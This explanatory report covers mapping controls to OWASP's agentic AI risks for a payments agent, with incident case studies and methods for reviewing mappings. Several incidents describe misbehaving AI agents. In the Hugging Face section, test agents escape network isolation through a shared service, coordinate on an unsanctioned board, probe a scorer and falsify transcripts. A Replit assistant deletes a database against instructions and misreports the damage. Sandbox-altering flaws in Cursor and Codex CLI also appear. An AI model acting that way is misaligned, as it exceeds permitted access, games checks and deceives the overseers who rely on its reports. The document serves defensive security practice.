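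OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its agentic list, which supports mapping controls on untrusted text to several risks. This count does not establish the claim in Help Net Security's headline that prompt injection causes most incidents, because some categories may have far more incidents than others.

The report also discusses Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent that works without human approval should be able to do at most two of three things: read private data, take in untrusted text, and send information outside the company. The payments agent can do all three, so a person would have to approve its actions. The rule leads to a decision about deployment, much like the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to keep agents to low-risk work.

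Two of the vulnerabilities concern the controls themselves. A flaw in Cursor let attackers make approved commands harmful, and the agent ran those commands without asking anyone because they were on its approved list. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI let the agent's own output change the limits of its sandbox. This flaw violates Schneider's condition that a program must not be able to alter its monitor. A mapping could have listed both controls as present, so testing such a control should include trying to change it from the agent's own account.

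OWASP also defines four levels of governance, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A company at level 2 has logs but checks them only periodically. At level 3, it watches agents continuously and has kill switches to pause them. If a company's governance is too weak for the agents it runs, OWASP recommends either investing in better controls or reducing the agents' permissions.

### The Hugging Face breach

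From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it had meant to keep the agents off the internet and had not told them to attack anyone. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

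Several OWASP entries apply. The agents left their assigned purpose without an outside attacker (ASI10), used credentials others had left exposed (ASI03), and communicated through an unapproved channel (ASI07). The breach also resembles a cascading failure (ASI08), because one agent's discoveries reached hundreds of others.

Network isolation was the main control that failed. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared software installation service that could connect to the internet. A check of each agent's own network settings might have passed. The isolation requirement should also cover every service the agent can reach, and the test should try to reach the internet through each one. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from indirect as well as direct internet access.

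The message board shows a gap in the run budget from the cascading-failure mapping. The budget counts only agent runs that pass through a common counter, but agents that leave each other notes in shared storage influence one another without starting new runs. The accounts department should therefore list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including the notes store and any free-text fields in the supplier register. It could then alert when agents with unrelated tasks start exchanging text in those places.

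OpenAI had several chances to notice before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What people or software noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to the hacking test and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
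| 5 July | An alert followed an outage; responders found that agents had gained administrator rights | Rebuilt the shared service and restricted access to it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked the next day whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related activity | Began to stop the test about five and a half hours later |
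| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in preserved files | Told Hugging Face and began containment |

OpenAI linked its agents to the breach seven days after the attack ended, 23 days after the alert of 27 June and 69 days after the first message on the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signals. The detection rule worked on 27 June, and responders understood much of what they found, but they had no response rule that made stopping the test the default. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance, although responders had found one the week before.

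OpenAI has since changed the default for severe alerts, and on-call staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A mapping record should state this kind of default next to the detection rule. For the payments agent, it could be "suspend the payment tool if nobody has explained the alert within 30 minutes".

Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. A language model sorted its security records, and correlations between the signals revealed the breach, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company then changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Since 11 July was a Saturday, slow weekend alerts may have been part of the problem.

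The breach also showed that an agent's transcript can be unreliable. METR found false entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. A hash chain would not expose this, but comparing the payments agent's transcript with the payment service's own record could.

### A poisoned package and a deleted database

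In March 2026, a supply-chain attack (ASI04) put a version of LiteLLM with a backdoor on PyPI, the public store for Python software, for three hours. Help Net Security reports that the package was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in that period. Automated systems can download a package repeatedly, so the number of downloads is not the number of victims. LiteLLM connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models, so a company could have installed it without choosing it.

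The publisher's control over who could release new versions failed because the attacker had a stolen publishing credential. Companies that used the package could have blocked the new release by requiring an exact version number and hash for every package. Help Net Security does not identify the record that revealed the backdoor, but a company's weekly review would have come far too late.

A company could block every release until it has been public for seven days. This would have avoided the LiteLLM backdoor, but it also delays security fixes, so urgent fixes would need a separate review. The rule depends on someone else finding the problem during the wait. The malicious MCP server postmark-mcp had 15 clean versions before its publisher added code to leak data, so a clean history is poor evidence that the next release is safe. A company needs to log the package name, version, hash and installation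 time on each machine to find out quickly whether a bad version reached its agents.

In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. No attacker was involved. OWASP lists the incident under Rogue Agents (ASI10), and it also shows misplaced trust in an agent's account of events (ASI09). The instruction was not a control, since the assistant still had permission to delete. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletion regardless of the model's output. The database log and a test of the backup would have been better evidence about the damage than the assistant's report.

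### What investigators ask companies to record

Investigators need the agent's activity logs, but also documentation of the system and details of its tools. A log may show that an agent called a tool, for example, without showing what the tool was able to do that day. Dutta and Moharir list the records they consider necessary to reconstruct an incident:

- prompts, tool calls and retrieved documents
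- human approvals
- writes to memory
- how long the company keeps these records and how it protects them from tampering

The Hugging Face investigation suggests that logs should also include messages between agents and the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI describes agents that looked for the test's answers online. METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning, concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. A log of only the files the agents opened could fit either explanation. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not remove an agent's reason to study the scorer.

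Someone also has to be able to analyse the records. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered attacker actions from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face used AI to help analyse them, but commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead, according to The Stack. A company should test its analysis software on realistic attack logs before an incident. Keeping the analysis in-house also avoids sending stolen credentials to another supplier.

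Records also need to be complete. METR's staff worked at OpenAI on three visits. On the last, they received a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier data, but even this set omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity. If every record carries task, agent and trace identifiers, staff can export a whole incident at once and count what is missing.

Legal reporting deadlines leave little time to assemble all this. Help Net Security lists deadlines of four hours for major incidents under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, and 24 hours for an early warning under NIS2, the EU's broader cybersecurity law. New York's RAISE Act gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours, and California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. These laws cover different organisations and incidents, so a company has to know in advance which deadline applies to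 each agent.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants companies to keep a systematic record of agent misbehaviour and open the most serious cases to independent investigators. Investigators would ask what drove the behaviour and how training and deployment contributed to it. They would need to know the exact model version, its instructions and the task conditions, which an ordinary security log may leave out.

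### What case reports cannot show

Case reports mostly cover attacks that succeeded. When a control works, there may be nothing to report, so a collection of incidents makes controls look less effective than they are. OpenAI's report includes some near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May. Outsiders would probably never have heard of that attempt if Hugging Face had not been breached. A company can count its own near misses by logging refused actions as carefully as successful ones.

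Incident reports also rarely give a base rate, the share of all agents or sessions in which the problem occurs. METR's report comes closer than most. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, so the 1,200 on the message board were roughly 1 to 6 percent of them. But this percentage cannot be applied to a company's payments agent, because the test agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products, and many of those that looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

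It is especially hard to know whether a missing control would have prevented an incident. OpenAI says that its current monitor, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company made this claim after studying the incident, and its report gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert on 27 June. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from its Codex product reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99 percent. This is stronger evidence because it compares behaviour with and without the safeguards, although OpenAI ran the experiments itself.

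Security vendors make similar claims. Elastic matches each stage of the breach to detection rules that its customers can already enable. The list helps defenders, but a rule that describes the right behaviour might still have been switched off, lacked the records it needed or raised so many false alarms that nobody read them. To test the claim, Elastic or a customer would have to run the rules on the recorded events and several weeks of ordinary traffic.

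Independent reports have limits too. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's response or check the claims in OpenAI's report.

Some incidents do include a fair test of a control. On 6 July, OpenAI brought the rebuilt software service online with new restrictions, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet through the service again. The restrictions had blocked the known routes, so a test that only repeated the earlier attacks would have passed without showing that the control could still be bypassed.

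## Reviewing a mapping and keeping it current

A mapping record that listed OpenAI's new network restrictions as tested would have been wrong within two days. Other records are wrong from the start because their author misjudged what a control does. A company therefore needs to check a mapping before using it and decide in advance what will prompt another check.

### Two independent reviewers

Two people who know the system receive the same list of risk and control pairs and the same definitions. For each pair, they independently decide whether the control acts on the risk and write a one-sentence reason. They then compare answers, discuss the differences and refer any they cannot settle to a third person. The written reasons make this discussion faster. For example, if one reviewer writes that the duplicate check prevents a second payment and the other writes that the agent can skip the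 check, they disagree about how the payment service works and can settle it with a test.

The reviewers need to work separately. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog of 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the team reports no agreement figure. This kind of check can catch mistakes, but it can't show whether someone who hadn't seen the labels would have chosen the same ones.

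*Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) maps ATT&CK techniques to tasks that protect the software supply chain. For an update in August 2026, two researchers separately judged 437 candidate links. They disagreed on 26, and another author resolved those disagreements. The update added 79 links.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement makes reviewers look more consistent than they are, because most controls have nothing to do with most risks and two careless reviewers would often both answer "unrelated". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

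κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "related". Suppose two reviewers judge 100 pairs, each marks 25 as related, and they agree on 80:

| | B: related | B: unrelated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: related | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A: unrelated | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

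Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625, or 62.5 percent, of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, this is "moderate" agreement. By comparison, Hamer and colleagues' two researchers reached 0.85.

The table is more informative to an auditor than the word "moderate". Reviewer B found only 15 of the 25 links that reviewer A found, so B's mapping lacks 40 percent of A's links. An auditor should not rely on either mapping alone. The 15 shared links are a reasonable starting point, and the 20 disputed pairs each need a written decision. Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the reviewers agree, since both could be wrong about a control in the same way.

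Measured agreement between reviewers also depends on the formula used. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 controls. They gave the same score in 60 percent of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7 percent. Kappa was 0.58 with a penalty proportional to the distance between scores, and 0.73 with a penalty based on the square of that distance. Some disagreements concerned controls that a project had documented but might not enforce, such as a vulnerability scan meant to block a release. Reviewers can avoid many of these disagreements by deciding beforehand which file or setting counts as evidence.

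Kappa and similar measures can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly every answer is the same. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for agents, reports one item on which 75 of 76 ratings were identical. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.00 because chance alone would have produced almost the same agreement. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for agent payments, uses a coefficient that is less sensitive to this problem. Its eight participants reproduced the original rater's severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. Reviewers should publish the counts next to any coefficient so readers can tell whether a low value reflects real disagreement.

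### Mappings drafted by language models

LatticeFlow AI's 41 controls and OWASP's ten risks make 410 pairs to check, so a reviewer might have a language model do the first pass. Tests of automated mapping have used different tasks and measures. Hamer and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether a given task mitigates a given attack technique. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, had an open model link software vulnerabilities to attack techniques and compared the results with mappings by MITRE's analysts. *AspisAI* (2026) presents a compliance framework, compares some of its links between standards with NIST's official ones, and tests simple keyword matching. *ThreatForest* (2026) cites a result for matching cloud configuration rules to control standards.

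Several of these results use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of proposed links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links that the software finds).

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, tasks and attack techniques (Hamer and colleagues) | Two researchers' agreed answers | Same answer on 82% of 150 pairs |
| Language model, vulnerabilities and techniques (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy) | MITRE's analysts | F1 of 0.39 on 121 vulnerabilities |
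| Framework's links between standards (*AspisAI*) | NIST's official references | 4 of 7 links identical |
| Keyword matching between standards (*AspisAI*) | The framework's own mapping | F1 of about 0.30 |
| Configuration rules and control standards (cited in *ThreatForest*) | Labelled test set | F1 of 0.86 on 6,694 pairs |

The 82 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "unrelated" would score just as well if 18 percent of the 150 pairs were related. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's figures are easier to interpret. About 43 percent of the techniques the model proposed matched the analysts', and it found 36 percent of the techniques the analysts had listed. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable, since experts also disagree about such links. The same model scored 0.465 on a sample of 30 vulnerabilities, so a company that tries a tool on a few dozen pairs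 could easily overestimate it.

Larger models may do better. On that sample of 30, a model with 122 billion parameters had an F1 score 0.13 higher than one with 35 billion. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, so these results are not an upper limit on the accuracy of automated mapping.

Asking several models and accepting the majority answer will not remove every error. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), three models read reports of malware behaviour to identify the ATT&CK techniques that the evidence supported. They did better than a public library of detection rules, but they also named techniques without evidence. All three missed masquerading, in which a malicious file poses as a legitimate one, in all 21 reports that experts had labelled with it.

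Another shortcut is to chain existing mappings together. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined a database that links vulnerabilities to attack techniques through two intermediate catalogs. The database assigned one technique, which concerns the path a computer searches for programs, to 53 percent of the vulnerabilities it labelled. A chain like this may make no sense as a whole even if each link is defensible. A company that mapped OWASP's list to NIST controls through two other frameworks would run the same risk. Hamer and colleagues also used chained mappings, but only as one of four methods. The first version of their mapping kept a link only if at least three methods found it, which left 251 of 4,458 candidates.

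Models can also check whether a company's written policies mention the controls in a standard. In *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that small models running on ordinary computers agreed well with experts. Their test covered only what the documents say, so a policy could pass even if nobody had switched on the control it describes. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) compares five models on crosswalks between AI safety documents, but its human check involved only three annotators and two pairs of documents.

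The accounts department could use a model to suggest links and have two people judge them. The reviewers should also examine a random sample of the pairs the model rejected, because otherwise nobody will notice the links it missed. Links that no person has checked need a separate label. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, marks its software's suggestions as unverified on each page of its public vulnerability site.

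### Four triggers for a new review

| Trigger | Example for the payments agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The catalog changes | A new edition widens an entry | Compare the editions and review the rows whose entries changed |
| The agent changes | It gets a new model, tool, MCP server or permission | Update the inventory, reopen entries marked "does not apply" and rerun the affected tests |
| A test or control fails | The payment service accepts an expired pass | Treat the risk as open, suspend payments or lower the limit, and recheck every row that relies on the pass |
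| An incident shows an unmapped path | A fraudster uses the free-text field of a bank transfer | Write the new chain of events as a row, with a test that reproduces it |

An agent bill of materials makes the second trigger easy to automate, since software can compare the current list of tools and servers with the one in the mapping. Permissions need a separate comparison because an existing tool can gain new rights without changing its name.

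A failed control needs the fastest response. If the payment service accepts an expired pass one morning, the finance manager needs to know that same morning. The record should show the risk as open until the test passes again, because marking the row "under review" would leave readers unsure whether the control still works.

### How much a catalog revision changes

In OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on 6,639 recorded incidents and the rest on practitioners' judgement. The new order is useful evidence about where many organisations have problems, but it does not change the payments agent's settings. The company might review its rows on excessive agency sooner, but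 it would have no reason to remove an output check just because improper output handling now ranks last.

In 2025, the entry on system prompt leakage covered the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. According to the security company Invicti, the 2026 version is called Hidden Context Exposure and covers any hidden operational context. For the payments agent, this could include the notes store and the amounts that trigger human approval. A test that only asks the agent to reveal its instructions would no longer cover the entry, so the team has to write new chains and tests.

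In OWASP's list, "LLM06" was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is Unbounded Consumption in 2026, so a row written for the 2025 list that cites only "LLM06" now appears to address a different risk. OWASP includes the year in its identifiers, and a mapping should always keep it.

Version 18 of MITRE's ATT&CK changed the catalog's advice on detection in October 2025. It deprecated "data sources", the categories that had grouped the records defenders should collect since 2021 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). It also replaced the old detection notes with detection strategies, each tied to one technique. A strategy usually refers to one to three analytics, which describe detection logic for a particular platform. The more specific "data components" remained, but MITRE gave most of them a major revision. A company whose telemetry requirements cite data sources should therefore cite data components instead and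 check that its logs still contain what the analytics need. A search for broken links won't find the outdated references, because MITRE has kept the old page online.

NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026, but it changed no controls and has not altered the documents it had already issued. The rename does not require the accounts department to retest anything, only to record both names so that staff can find older and newer papers.

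### Versions, change logs and retired identifiers

Version pinning means recording the exact edition of everything a row depends on. For the payments agent, this includes the catalog, the model, the agent's instructions, the payment rules and the log format. Hamer and colleagues state in their August 2026 update that they used ATT&CK version 16.1, although version 18 had appeared ten months earlier. Readers can therefore tell that the mapping may need further checks before use with a newer edition.

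Their change log also records that the update did not remove or modify any existing links, so anyone who reviewed the first version needs to examine only the additions. The accounts department's log should be equally specific. If an entry read only "Updated ASI03", every reader would have to compare the versions. An auditor would know what to check from an entry such as "credential lifetime reduced from 30 to 10 minutes after a failed test on 4 November".

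MITRE's *Updates* (2026) comes with a machine-readable change log, which a program can compare with the identifiers in a mapping to find the rows that need attention. MITRE retires an entry by either revoking or deprecating it. Software can suggest a new identifier for a revoked entry because it has a successor, but a person has to decide what a row should now refer to if its entry was deprecated, since deprecated entries have no successor.

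Ignoring retired identifiers can distort results. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy combined mappings that used different ATT&CK editions, so one technique could appear under two identifiers. They replaced revoked identifiers with their successors because a correct answer would otherwise have counted as an error.

A company should keep retired rows, record when and why each was retired, and never give an old identifier to a new risk. Old entries can return, as when version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, restored a mobile technique last seen in version 11. Also, an incident report from three years ago will contain the old identifiers.

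### Regression tests for models and prompts

A regression test checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. The payments agent needs these tests after every change to its model or its standing instructions, even if the payment service itself has not changed.

If the payment service accepts a bad request sent to it directly, that one failure is enough to block the release. Tests that go through the model need many runs. If the old model tried to pay the forged account in 5 of 100 runs and the new one tries in 9, the difference could easily be chance, but 20 would be a clear warning. The payment service should refuse every attempt, but more attempts mean the company depends more on that one check. The team should also run ordinary payment tasks, since an update can make an agent so cautious that it stops paying genuine suppliers.

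Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tested whether adding machine-made labels to the training data would improve a small classifier. The labels appeared to do harm in a single comparison and to help in a comparison over five runs, but further repetitions showed no reliable gain. Results varied even with identical settings, and three such runs found 63.6, 68.3 and 68.5 percent of the correct techniques among the top five suggestions. Part of the problem was that the software picked the best of 40 saved versions using the same small test that produced the final score. A team that reruns a failed test until it passes makes a similar mistake, so it should set the number of runs and the pass mark before it starts.

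### Using other companies' incidents

OWASP publishes a quarterly roundup of exploits against AI systems. The edition for April to June 2026 covers six cases, and the one for July to September links each case to both of OWASP's top-ten lists, with references to published vulnerabilities where they exist. For each case, the accounts department can ask whether its agent has the affected component and which row lists a control that would have stopped the attack. If the component is present and no row applies, the department adds a row for the case. Because OWASP selects the cases, a risk that appears three times in one quarter has not necessarily become more common.

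Comparing a set of tests with the Agent Incident Registry can show what the tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. The benchmark covered only 3 of the registry's 12 attack surfaces, and every case began with an attacker, while the registry includes 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. A payments team that tests only forged emails would have the same gap. It could start to close it by adding a test with a genuine payment reminder that the agent might mistake for a second bill.

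### Three measures of upkeep

The following values are invented, for a mapping with 40 rows.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rows with a passing test | 30 of 40, or 75% | Deleting difficult rows raises it |
| Age since last review | Median 50 days; oldest 400 days | A quick signature resets the clock |
| Share of required log fields arriving | 20 of 21, or 95% | An average can hide the loss of a vital field |

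Rows without a test have to count as not passing. Counting only the 32 rows with tests would give 94 percent for the same 30 passes. The oldest age belongs next to the median because one neglected row on bank account changes could matter more than 20 fresh ones.

The share of log fields received is the measure most likely to give early warning, for example when an update renames a field. The log entry for a refused payment has 21 fields. If only the field that records the source of each argument goes missing, the company still receives 95 percent of the fields but loses the one it most needs after a forged email. It should therefore report each field separately and set an alert for the few that its detection rules use. The payment service should supply the expected number of entries, because a count taken from the log would leave out any payment the log missed.

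### Scheduled or event-driven review

If reviews happen only once a quarter, a change waits about 45 days for review on average, and up to 90. If a new tool let a dishonest supplier collect the full £9,000 weekly limit, the company would lose about £58,000 in 45 days. Reviewing the affected rows before the tool goes live would take a few hours.

Event-driven review works only if someone or something reports the event. A tool may change behind the same name and description, or a finance manager may gradually stop reading requests, without anyone reporting it. Old exceptions, such as the long-lived exclusions in Sigma's detection rules, also rarely attract attention. A scheduled review gives someone a reason to look at these things even when nothing seems to have happened.

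If two people each spend 30 minutes per row on 40 rows, a full review takes 40 person-hours, or 160 a year if done quarterly. The accounts department could instead review affected rows whenever one of the four triggers occurs, and hold a shorter quarterly session for OWASP's roundup, the existing exceptions and the rows with the greatest possible loss. A full review once a year would cover the rest. MITRE's recent releases came out in April and October, so the quarterly sessions in May and November could include the changes to ATT&CK.
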